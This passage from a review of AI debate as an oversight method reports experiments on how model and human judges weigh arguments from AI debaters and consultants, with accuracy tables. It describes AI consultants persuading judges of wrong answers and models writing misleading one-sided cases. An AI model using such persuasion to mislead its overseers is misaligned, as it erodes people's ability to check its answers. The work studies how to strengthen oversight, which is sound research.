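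Wang and colleagues wanted to train the judge on debates like those it would face later. They split the training videos in half, trained debaters on each half, and had them debate the videos in the other half. The judge learned from these debates, from debates written by GPT-5.5, and from some videos with no debate. The table gives results on 1,324 new videos. The last column covers harmless videos with features that might suggest a scam, such as a free gift card.

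| Version of the judge | Accuracy | Lookalikes wrongly called scams |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no debate | 82.3% | 34.8% |
| Untrained, with debate | 80.9% | 39.6% |
| Trained on labeled videos only | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Trained on debates, judging without one | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Trained on debates, judging with one | 93.4% | 4.4% |

Training on labeled videos alone accounts for 10.4 of the 11.1 points gained. Training on debates adds 0.6, and reading a debate before the verdict adds 0.1, a difference of one or two videos. The small judge mostly learned to recognize scams. Debate reduced false alarms, but the last two rows of the table differ by only about nine lookalike videos.

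Training on debates did more to protect the judge from misleading arguments. Wang and colleagues took videos that each judge had classified correctly and added a one-sided case for the wrong answer, using genuine evidence. The untrained judge changed 8.5% of its correct verdicts. The judge trained only on labels changed 12.9%, despite being much more accurate, and the judge trained on debates changed only 2.2%. GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading arguments for both training and testing, so the debate-trained judge may have learned to resist that model's style in particular.

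Debates can also help a weak model label training data for a stronger one. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a small model on true labels, with debates by a larger model as context, and then trained the larger model on the small model's labels. They found that the debates helped the small model extract reliable information from the larger one, and that combining several small models made the labels more robust.

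### Trained judges in the image experiment

The 2018 debate proposal included a small experiment on images, which OpenAI described as a preliminary proof of concept. The judge was a classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two AI agents that could see the whole image chose which pixels to reveal, and the judge did better with their choices than with random pixels.

Researchers later rebuilt this experiment and described it in a forum post. They divided each image of a handwritten digit into 36 squares and let the judge see four. When the four were chosen at random, the judge recognized 60.6% of the digits, while a classifier that saw the full image recognized 99.2%.

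Unlike the 2018 experiment, the new version compared debate with open consultancy. The consultant named a digit and chose all four squares. In debate, the first agent named a digit, and an opponent chose half of the squares to undermine its case. Both searched for the squares that would sway the judge most, since they could not write arguments.

The researchers first used a judge trained only on random squares and measured how often the agent named the right answer. On six sets of images, including digits, clothes and everyday objects, the consultant's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 points as its search improved, because it found rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge. With an opponent, accuracy stayed fairly steady, and at the strongest search setting debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than the consultant.

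However, averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of four squares worked almost as well as debate, which never beat this average by more than 2.9 points. The average works like a vote in which each voter sees different evidence, so it is more useful than asking one judge repeatedly about the same transcript. The opponent seems to have helped mostly by keeping the agent from exploiting the judge through its choice of squares.

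The researchers then trained a separate judge for each protocol on the squares that agents chose against that judge as it learned. These judges also saw which digit the agent had named. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 94.4% with open consultancy and 93.3% to 94.1% with two-turn debates under three scoring rules. Four-turn debates did worse, at 88% to 89%. On a harder set of clothing images, accuracy was 75.5% with consultancy and 75.3% to 76.1% with two-turn debates.

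The trained judges had learned to accept the agent's answer almost every time. This worked because they also marked down false answers when the squares showed they were wrong, so the agent usually did best by giving the true answer. Judges who could not tell which agent had chosen which square were about equally accurate, which suggests that judges made little use of the fact that the agents were opposed.

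In 2018, debate looked effective when compared with random pixels. Later results suggest that a single agent choosing the evidence can help just as much once the judge has learned how agents choose it. If so, adding an opponent helps because an untrained judge has defects, and training the judge better can provide the same benefit.

Results from image debates may not carry over to debates in words, though. In a debate in words, debaters can supply some of the reasoning the judge would otherwise have to do, whereas a square of an image only supplies evidence. The opponent in the image debates also used half of a very small allowance of squares. Arnesen and colleagues' trained judge still did slightly better with debate than with double consultancy.

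### What a larger model would cost

Three votes triple the cost of judging. Four worked examples of up to 1,600 tokens each make the judge read perhaps six times as much, though it can still answer with a single letter. Both increases are small compared with the cost of the debate itself, and a more expensive judge would also add little. In Khan and colleagues' main experiments, two debaters each wrote 16 candidate arguments in each of three rounds, 96 in all, and another model call had to rate each one.

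In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the untrained Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters scored 88.1%, 5.8 points more than the untrained version with 8 billion. Training the smaller model on labels raised its score by 10.4 points, almost twice as much. The training required 5,290 videos with labels that people had checked, but the trained model was cheaper to run than the larger one. The researchers did not train the larger model, which might also have improved.

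Labels are the harder requirement to meet. There is no answer key for the work of a system stronger than any judge, so the judge would have to learn on easier tasks and apply the skill to harder ones. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this by training a judge on several tasks, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new task, but had not yet run the experiment. Errors that remain after training could also be serious, since *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a small number of wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns.

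## Experiments with people as judges

Experimenters used voting, examples and training to improve judges that were language models. Replacing the model with a person is a bigger change, and in 2024 it raised accuracy more than voting or worked examples had. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 76% and their human judges scored 88% after debates on the same questions. People have a less clear advantage in later experiments, partly because newer models can already answer many of the questions on their own.

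### Debates between people

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate for people who could skim the story. Michael and colleagues later hid the story from the judges and recruited stronger debaters. Nineteen people, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but the judges were always people.

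| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The 10-point lead for debate between people was statistically significant (p = 0.04), while the 2-point difference with GPT-4 was not. Human consultants were much better than GPT-4 at defending wrong answers, deceiving the judge 40% of the time compared with 13%.

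Judges decided when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the consultancy judges would have scored better on average by stopping at once with 50% on each answer.

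The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The debates began in February 2023, but the researchers added consultancy only in June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. Any practice the judges had gained by June would have favored consultancy.

### People and a model on the same questions

Khan and colleagues tested human judges with AI debaters and consultants. They recruited 30 fluent English speakers with good general reasoning skills and trained them for a week on easier questions, showing them the right answers. They then kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with the group's and who explained their verdicts well. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right 78% of the time after consultancy and 88% after debate. Letting them question the debaters made no difference.

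The model judge answered the same 47 questions, so these results give all four combinations of judge and protocol.

| | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
| Human judges | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| Gain from people | 24 points | 12 points | |

Debate removed about the same share of errors for both judges, 48% of the model's and 45% of the people's. In percentage points of accuracy, debate and human judges look like substitutes, because each adds about half as much when the other is present. But for the two gains to add up in full, people would have had to score 100% with debate (54 + 22 + 24).

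People may also have been close to their limit. Earlier annotators who could read the whole story scored 89% on a slightly harder set of questions. If 89% were the most a person could score, debate would have added 10 of the 11 points available. But when Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on each question, accuracy after debate rose to between 95% and 98%. The debates therefore often contained enough evidence to do better than 89%, so this limit is probably only part of the explanation.

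The apparent substitution between better protocols and stronger judges also depends on using consultancy as the baseline. Compared with unaided judging, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people (from 60% to 88%) and the model (from 48% to 76%), so the gains from debate and from the stronger judge add up exactly. The unaided human score is less certain because researchers measured it later, on 24 different questions.

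Consultancy added 18 points for people but only 6 for the model, which usually chose the answer a persuasive consultant argued for. An opponent and a judge's own skepticism both protect against a one-sided case, so it makes sense that having one reduces the gain from adding the other.

With 47 questions, the model's accuracy under each protocol has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. The 12-point shortfall is less than two of its own standard errors from zero, so this table alone is not enough to establish that debate and human judges are substitutes.

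People and models also differed in what persuaded them. Khan and colleagues ran another human trial with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Model judges had rated the two 139 points apart, but they gave very similar results when people judged. People were also underconfident after debates, whereas the model judge was overconfident. People were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

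### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges rarely have an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. A person overseeing an AI system, however, will often have a view before hearing any argument, and may hold on to it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The researchers chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 with skeptical views. GPT-4o argued and cited sources in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and the judges gave a verdict before and after each one.

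Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with almost the same gain among skeptics and people with mainstream views. After consultancy, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among skeptics but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among people with mainstream views. Accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy for the mainstream group and 4.7 points higher for skeptics, though the difference for skeptics was not statistically significant.

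Consultants persuaded some judges of the right answer and others of the wrong one. When a consultant argued for the right answer to a judge who had started out wrong, 75% of judges changed their minds. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started out right, 51% did. Judges were more easily persuaded of the right answer, but more of them had started out right, so about 71 answers changed from right to wrong and about 62 from wrong to right.

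Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from giving up right answers. Among judges who were at least 70% confident at the start, 13% gave up a right answer after debate, compared with 27% after consultancy. Debate was no better at correcting these judges when they started out wrong. A third switched to the right answer after debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

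The researchers also gave the claims to model judges. After debate, GPT-4o scored 69.8% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%, about the same as people. After consultancy, Qwen scored about 52%, 19 points lower than after debate, while people scored 60%. Replacing Qwen with people therefore added about 8 points under consultancy and nothing under debate. The same pattern appeared in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but here no judge scored near 100%, so a ceiling on accuracy is a less likely explanation for the lack of improvement under debate.

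GPT-4o did better when told to judge as a particular participant would, with that person's background and beliefs. It scored 78.5% after debates tailored to that persona and 77.3% when the debaters did not know the persona, so most of the gain came from changing the judge.

### Human judges in the 2026 experiment

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger test of prior beliefs, with newer models as debaters and 507 human judgments. They wrote 100 questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Someone who falsely believes supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also think American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific question, each taking three turns of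 up to 100 words. Each person judged only one question, so nobody could learn from one debate how to judge the next.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat if people had just guessed again. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, which is little more than one standard error for groups of 92 and 80 people, the sizes that fit the percentages.

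Results from another group in the study suggest a smaller benefit. These people read a debate and then discussed it with others. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0% before any discussion, but that gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who changed their minds on one question would do better on a related one. After reading a debate, another group answered a different question on the same topic and scored 58.4%. The researchers see this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the group may have done no better than guessing.

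### The same debates with models as judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to language models. The table gives accuracy before and after debate, without any planted beliefs for the models.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
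| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Even after debate, people were far less accurate than every model except Gemma, a small open model. The models probably knew most of the answers from their training data. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as it did for people here and for the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment. When a model already knows the answer, debate mostly adds a well-written argument against that answer.

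Gemma's results show how much harm that argument can do to a weak judge. It started with the right answer on nearly three quarters of the questions and ended close to chance, while GPT-5.2 became more accurate. For these two judges, ability and debate were complements on any scale. However, the change in accuracy did not rise steadily with ability across the models in between. Claude Sonnet 4 started level with GPT-5.2 but became less accurate.

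Planting beliefs, half of which were false, in the models lowered their starting accuracy to about 50% and changed which models benefited from debate. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. GPT-5.2 gained only 1 point. When its planted belief was false, its accuracy fell from 16.7% before the debate to 5.6% after.

These results may partly reflect how each model followed its instructions. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been obeying the first instruction rather than misjudging the debate.

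### Voting and discussion

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, four to eight people judged each question under each protocol. Pooling their verdicts with the best methods raised accuracy after debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. These methods added up the judges' confidence in each answer, with or without extra weight for high confidence, and chose the answer with the larger total. Pooling also helped under consultancy, but accuracy remained higher after debate.

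If people judge independently and are each right 88% of the time, a majority of five is right 98.6% of the time. The human panels came close to that, whereas GPT-4-Turbo gained only 4 points from voting, because it repeated most of its errors. But each person read a newly written debate, while the model judged one transcript several times. This helped the human panels, because if the debater with the right answer missed the decisive passage in one debate, it had another chance in the next. Khan and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from the extra judges and how much from the extra debates.

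Voting contributed less in Carro and colleagues' study, although it produced their highest human accuracy. They grouped the verdicts of people who had judged debates and took the majority verdict in each group. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Most of these gains came from the debate. Individuals from the same groups scored 61.3% after it, so voting added only about 1 point, or 4 with weighting. Voting amplifies individuals' advantage over chance, and these judges had a much smaller advantage than Khan and colleagues' trained judges.

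Confidence was a useful guide for single judges as well. Among the most confident 28% of verdicts, accuracy was 75%.

Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Other participants deliberated with two language models, each arguing for a different answer. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the gain could easily be due to chance.

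Panels of three model judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, were less accurate when they had to reach a consensus (44.0%) than when they did not (49.0%). Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three judges had started with a true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority changed sides 54% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25% when it did not.

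Discussion helped the mixed panels of seven judges, which drew on a pool of five models, but Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels. That test could show whether the benefit came from the discussion itself or just from the models making different mistakes.

### When the AI system is usually right

In ordinary consultancy and debate, judges know that an argument is as likely to be wrong as right. But people who use an AI system every day know that it is usually right, so they have reason to defer to it and to notice mainly the evidence in its favor. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on this problem.

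In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could chat with GPT-3.5, which answered three of the four correctly. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

Half of the participants first read an argument for each answer, much as in double consultancy. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The arguments did make people defer less to GPT-3.5 and answer more accurately on the questions it got wrong, although the researchers had not planned the second comparison in advance. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024 with model judges in open debate.

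In the second experiment, 106 hired freelancers answered 48 questions each and had far more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

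Money may have affected how carefully people worked. The first wave of 67 participants received a flat fee per question, and the group with the list scored significantly worse than the others, at 72% compared with 74%. In the second wave, participants earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right, and the group with the list scored 75%, compared with 74% for the others. But the instructions also changed between the waves, and the researchers had not planned to analyze the waves separately.

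In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model were more accurate than either the model alone or people alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzed their data and found that on general-knowledge questions, people who had longer conversations were less often right. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

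### What a more able person might add

None of these experiments compared groups of people chosen for higher and lower ability, but the first *Confirmation bias* experiment did measure participants' reasoning. Performance on the main task had a correlation of 0.25 with scores on a numeracy test and 0.15 with scores on a test of logical syllogisms. It had no significant link with scores on a test of the tendency to reject tempting wrong answers, and none of the three scores predicted results in the fuller statistical models. Each person answered only four questions, so luck accounts for much of the difference between participants, and the true link with ability could be stronger. The participants were also chatting with a model that was usually right, which is a different task from judging a debate.

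Khan and colleagues selected judges for reasoning skill, but the nine people they dropped did not take part in the main test, so the benefit of selection is unknown. Among the remaining judges, accuracy varied less from person to person after debate than after consultancy. This suggests that the choice of judge matters less when there is an opponent, which fits the idea that better protocols and stronger judges are substitutes. Chance would explain some of the difference, since scores around 78% (consultancy) vary more than scores around 88% (debate).

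Michael and colleagues' judges also varied in accuracy. Together, the best two judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. If every judge had the same 84% chance of being right, a given pair would get all 36 right about once in 500 tries. The result is less surprising because the pair was picked out afterwards as the best, but it still suggests some difference in skill. That skill might be patience or debating experience rather than intelligence.

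The causes of wrong verdicts give a rough limit on how much a better judge could raise accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges were wrong 16% of the time, and in 38% of those cases they had missed a clear argument from the debater with the right answer. A judge who never missed one would gain at most 6 percentage points. Judges had also stopped too soon in a third of the wrong verdicts, either after a single round or just after changing their minds. The researchers point out that requiring one more round would prevent this, so a change of protocol could avoid some of the same errors as a more patient judge.

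Perfect attention from judges would have raised accuracy by at most 3 percentage points in Khan and colleagues' debates, where 12% of verdicts were wrong and a quarter of those involved inattention. Better judges could gain more in consultancy, where 22% of verdicts were wrong. In 74% of those, the judge had not obtained the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Perfect questioning could therefore add up to 16 points, but even a very able person may not think to ask about a passage they have never seen, and the human judges in static consultancy could not ask anything.

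## Experiments that change both the judge and the protocol

Replacing a model judge with a person changes many things at once. Swapping one model for another is a cleaner test because both can read exactly the same transcripts. Three teams have tested different model judges under more than one protocol in enough detail to compare the gains, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, a better protocol helped strong judges more than weak ones, while in another it helped weak judges more.

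### One set of transcripts, several judges

Khan and colleagues showed the same debates and consultancies about QuALITY stories to several model judges. They published the accuracies only as plots, which show that stronger judges were more accurate than weak ones after a debate, but hardly more accurate after consultancy. Every judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and the gap was larger for stronger judges.

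Debate's lead in performance gap recovered grew as well, while the share that consultancy recovered fell. Consultancy's share fell because stronger judges scored much higher with the story to read but about the same after consultancy. Suppose a weak judge scores 46% unaided, 54% after consultancy and 76% with the story (invented figures). Consultancy then closes 8 of 30 points, or 27% of the gap. GPT-4-Turbo also scored 54% after consultancy, but that closed only 13% of its gap, because it scored 92.5% with the story.

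Even a strong judge probably gets too little information from a one-sided case to evaluate it well. The judge has to find any flaws on its own, and GPT-4-Turbo rarely disagreed with a persuasive consultant. In a debate, the judge can compare two cases, and stronger judges seem to do this better.

In the tournament that Khan and colleagues used to rate their debaters, three models judged the same matches, in which the two debaters swapped sides on 291 questions. The table shows how often each judge chose the first-named debater, which was the more persuasive overall. A judge that could not tell their arguments apart would choose it half the time.

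| Match | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (best of 32) against GPT-3.5 (best of 8) | 69.6% | 74.7% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (best of 4, revised after criticism) against GPT-3.5 (best of 2) | 71.0% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude 2.1 (revised after criticism) against GPT-3.5 (one sample) | 70.5% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 2.1 (one sample each) | 57.8% | 60.7% | 58.2% |

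In the first three matches, GPT-4-Turbo separated the debaters most sharply and GPT-3.5-Turbo least. But GPT-4-Turbo had also selected the best arguments or criticisms for at least one debater in each of those matches, so it was judging material it had already rated highly. The last match used no such selection, and GPT-4-Turbo separated the debaters no more sharply than the other judges did. Those two debaters were closer in skill, which made them harder to tell apart. Still, some of GPT-4-Turbo's advantage as a judge may come from the selection, in which case debate's lead grows less with judge strength than the plots suggest.

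The length of the debates also favored the strong judge, because the third round lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy but not GPT-4-Turbo's. With one or two rounds, the gap in accuracy between the judges would probably have been smaller.

All of these results come from tasks where a text is hidden from the judge. On tasks where nothing was hidden, Claude 2 gained nothing from GPT-4's debates. Khan and colleagues suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments, and suggested trying again with the next generation of models.

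### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran a much broader test later in 2024, with about five million calls to language models. Gemini Pro 1.5 did all the arguing in the main experiments. Of the four judges, Gemma 7B was the weakest, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were roughly level, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. The comparison between debate and the unaided judge is more complicated. The researchers show accuracies only in plots, but they describe the direction of each difference and give some p-values.

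| Judge | Debate against unaided, hidden-text tasks | Debate against unaided, visible text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On visible tasks, debate hurt the weakest judge, Gemma, and the strongest, Pro 1.5, and helped one of the two in between. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so they consider its result a poor guide to oversight. They regard GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges, and conclude that debate helped such judges slightly or not at all. The p-values for those two differ, but both are fairly close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the difference is weak evidence that the two judges responded differently.

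On questions with images, only Pro 1.5 could act as judge, and the difference between debate and answering alone was not significant (p = 0.11).

On hidden-text tasks, every judge, including Gemma, did best when it could read the article itself. Gemma could evidently use the text but not a debate about it. A judge seems to need a certain amount of skill before debate helps it. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, debates also made a later small model, Gemma-3-4B, less accurate.

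### Changes that made no difference

Kenton and colleagues also varied details of the protocol and the judge's instructions. Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one, dropping best-of-four sampling, or having debaters take turns instead of writing simultaneously had no significant effect on accuracy. Showing the judge each question with the answers in both orders made the results slightly less variable but didn't change average accuracy.

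Six worked examples didn't significantly help the judges either, although examples had helped GPT-4-Turbo, but not GPT-3.5, in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

Asking judges to reason step by step before answering either made no significant difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge who writes out its own reasoning may disregard better reasoning from the debaters. If so, improving a judge on its own can make it worse at using the protocol.

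They have another explanation for why debate did poorly against the unaided judge. Developers train and select models largely on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is a much less familiar task. A little training in judging might therefore raise accuracy after debate more than it raises unaided accuracy.

### What the best judge got wrong

To see how debates fail on visible tasks, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had given the wrong verdict. Twelve concerned artificial logic puzzles from the PrOntoQA dataset. Each puzzle gives rules and facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a statement like "Fae is not herbivorous" follows from them.

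In 11 of those 12 debates, the judge made a logical error. The debater with the right answer had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this information. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, human judges went wrong mostly because the debater with the right answer had not quoted the decisive passage.

A better judge could thus gain a lot from the logic debates even if the debaters wrote the same arguments. But a judge able to follow the correction might also be able to solve the puzzle alone, so the debate might account for little of its higher score afterward.

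The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, whose questions can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by choosing an interpretation that suited that answer. Only three of the 12 errors resulted from the judge's logic or attention. The rest involved weak arguments for the right answer or a fact that the judge could not check.

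*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) builds on the same design and varies the strength of both judge and debaters. The results were similar on TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, the strength of the judge and debaters made little difference. Kenton and colleagues had pointed out that language models have probably learned many of the relevant facts already, which would leave the debaters little to add.

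### Experts who may change their minds

In 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested their disagreement resolution protocol on hard exam questions, with nothing hidden from the judge. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult questions from many fields). One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each expert first answered alone, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which the two experts disagreed and one of them was right.

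One example is a number puzzle in which the player must make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. The question asks for the correct intermediate result, which is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Claude found this, while GPT-4o answered 6 and had to defend that answer for five rounds of debate. GPT-4o kept returning to 3 × 7 + 3, and Claude kept pointing out that this uses only three of the four numbers.

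In disagreement resolution, GPT-4o was allowed to drop its answer after seeing Claude's equation. At each of up to five turns, both experts list every point on which their arguments conflict and say whose argument is stronger on each. The judge then reads their final positions and may accept or overrule them.

The judges were two weak models, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-4o-mini. Across both, accuracy averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution, 57.0% with double consultancy, 49.2% with debate and 19.6% unaided. The table gives each judge's average over the six sets of questions (three benchmarks for each of two pairs of experts), with each set weighted equally.

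| Judge | Unaided | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.3% | 54.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 59.4% | 51.7% | 62.2% |

Debate's 30-point lead over the unaided judge could come entirely from narrowing the options. The unaided judge had to pick from all of them, while the judge of a debate had to pick between two experts' answers. Choosing at random between those two would score 50%, slightly more than the judges scored after reading five rounds of argument.

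Debate was also about 8 points worse than double consultancy for both judges, but it was 2 points better on the hidden-text questions in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. An opponent's replies may do more harm when the judge cannot follow an argument about graduate-level physics.

### One case in detail

The clearest case of substitution is GPQA with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as the experts, a set of 101 questions.

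| | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Gain from protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 46.8% | 74.3% | 27.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.2% | 77.2% | 8.0 points |
| Gain from judge | 22.4 points | 2.9 points | |

When the baseline is Gemma as the judge and debate as the protocol, changing only the judge raises accuracy by 22.4 points, and changing only the protocol raises it by 27.5. Making both changes brings accuracy to 77.2%, so either change alone gives most of the combined gain. If the two gains added up, accuracy would be 96.7%.

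Disagreement resolution removed 52% of Gemma's errors and 26% of GPT-4o-mini's, so the two changes are substitutes whether gains are measured in percentage points or as a share of errors removed. The interaction is −19.5 percentage points. Its standard error would be about 9 points with four separate samples of 101 questions each, and is probably smaller because the same questions were used throughout.

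GPT-4o-mini is the more capable model in general, but it is not obviously the stronger judge here, because both models scored 22.8% on these questions unaided, roughly what guessing among four options would give. GPT-4o-mini's advantage appeared only when it had arguments to read. With double consultancy, it scored 66.7% and Gemma 45.2%. So the judges differed in how well they weighed arguments rather than in how well they knew the science.

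Changing the protocol also helped Gemma more than GPT-4o-mini on two of the other five sets of questions, GPQA and SuperGPQA with GPT-4o and Claude as the experts. On the remaining three, it helped GPT-4o-mini more, by 4 to 11 points. Those are the sets on which GPT-4o-mini had been the worse judge of debates. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, it scored 34.7% after debates between GPT-4o and Claude, while Gemma scored 44.3%.

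The pattern arose because the two judges finished within 4 points of each other on every set with disagreement resolution, so whichever judge had done worse with debate had more to gain from the change of protocol. The substitution in the GPQA case means only that the choice of judge hardly mattered under the new protocol.

### How little the judge had to do

The experts nearly always reached agreement, and the judge nearly always accepted their answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the experts agreed in 607 cases and stayed divided in 12. The judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of those 607.

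Under the protocol, the judge was supposed to confirm that the experts' shared reasoning was sound and overrule it otherwise. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy figures imply that the experts agreed on a wrong answer more than 200 times and that the judge let almost all of those errors through. Recognizing these false agreements could have raised accuracy by more than 30 points, whereas settling the 12 open disputes perfectly could have raised it by at most 2.

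The experts' stated confidence would not have helped it much. The experts rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Jiang and colleagues counted a high rating as a 75% chance of being right and scored each rating by its squared error, so a highly confident expert scores about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 averaged about 0.07 when its final answer was right and about 0.54 when it was wrong, so it must have reported high confidence nearly every time.

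Since the judge mostly deferred, the fair comparison is with deferring to one expert. Answering alone, the better expert of each pair, Claude or Kimi K2, was right in 64.6% of cases on average, compared with 62.1% for disagreement resolution. Anyone who knew which model was generally stronger could have done slightly better by copying its first answer.

The results behind that average vary widely. Discussion beat the better expert by 6 to 12 points on GPQA but did slightly worse than the better expert on SuperGPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude finished with the right answer only about 38% of the time, though Claude alone had been right in 63.6% of cases. Across the three benchmarks, GPT-4o adopted the other expert's answer in 86% of its decisions. Claude did so in 46%, often enough to lose many answers it had got right.

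Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each expert was right about half the time, so copying either one would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged 58.8% over the 12 combinations of judge, experts and benchmark, and debate averaged 42.4%. Disagreement resolution therefore did better than copying an expert when nobody could know in advance which one to trust. The choice of judge still made no difference to its average accuracy, which was 58.8% with both judges.

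### Stronger judges and disagreement resolution

Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 to widen the range of judges, then ranked the three judges on each benchmark by their unaided scores. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points more accurate than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate for the two stronger groups. They suggest that stronger judges can extract useful signals from a conflict that only confuses weaker ones.

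Their formal model predicts such a reversal, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from only one pair, GPT-4o and Claude, because the judges' unaided scores hardly differed on the other pair's questions. Each group averages three results, one per benchmark. The ranking is also doubtful because it places GPT-4o-mini below Gemma on two of the three benchmarks. On GPQA, they differed by two questions out of 126.

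### Why the gain grows in one study and shrinks in another

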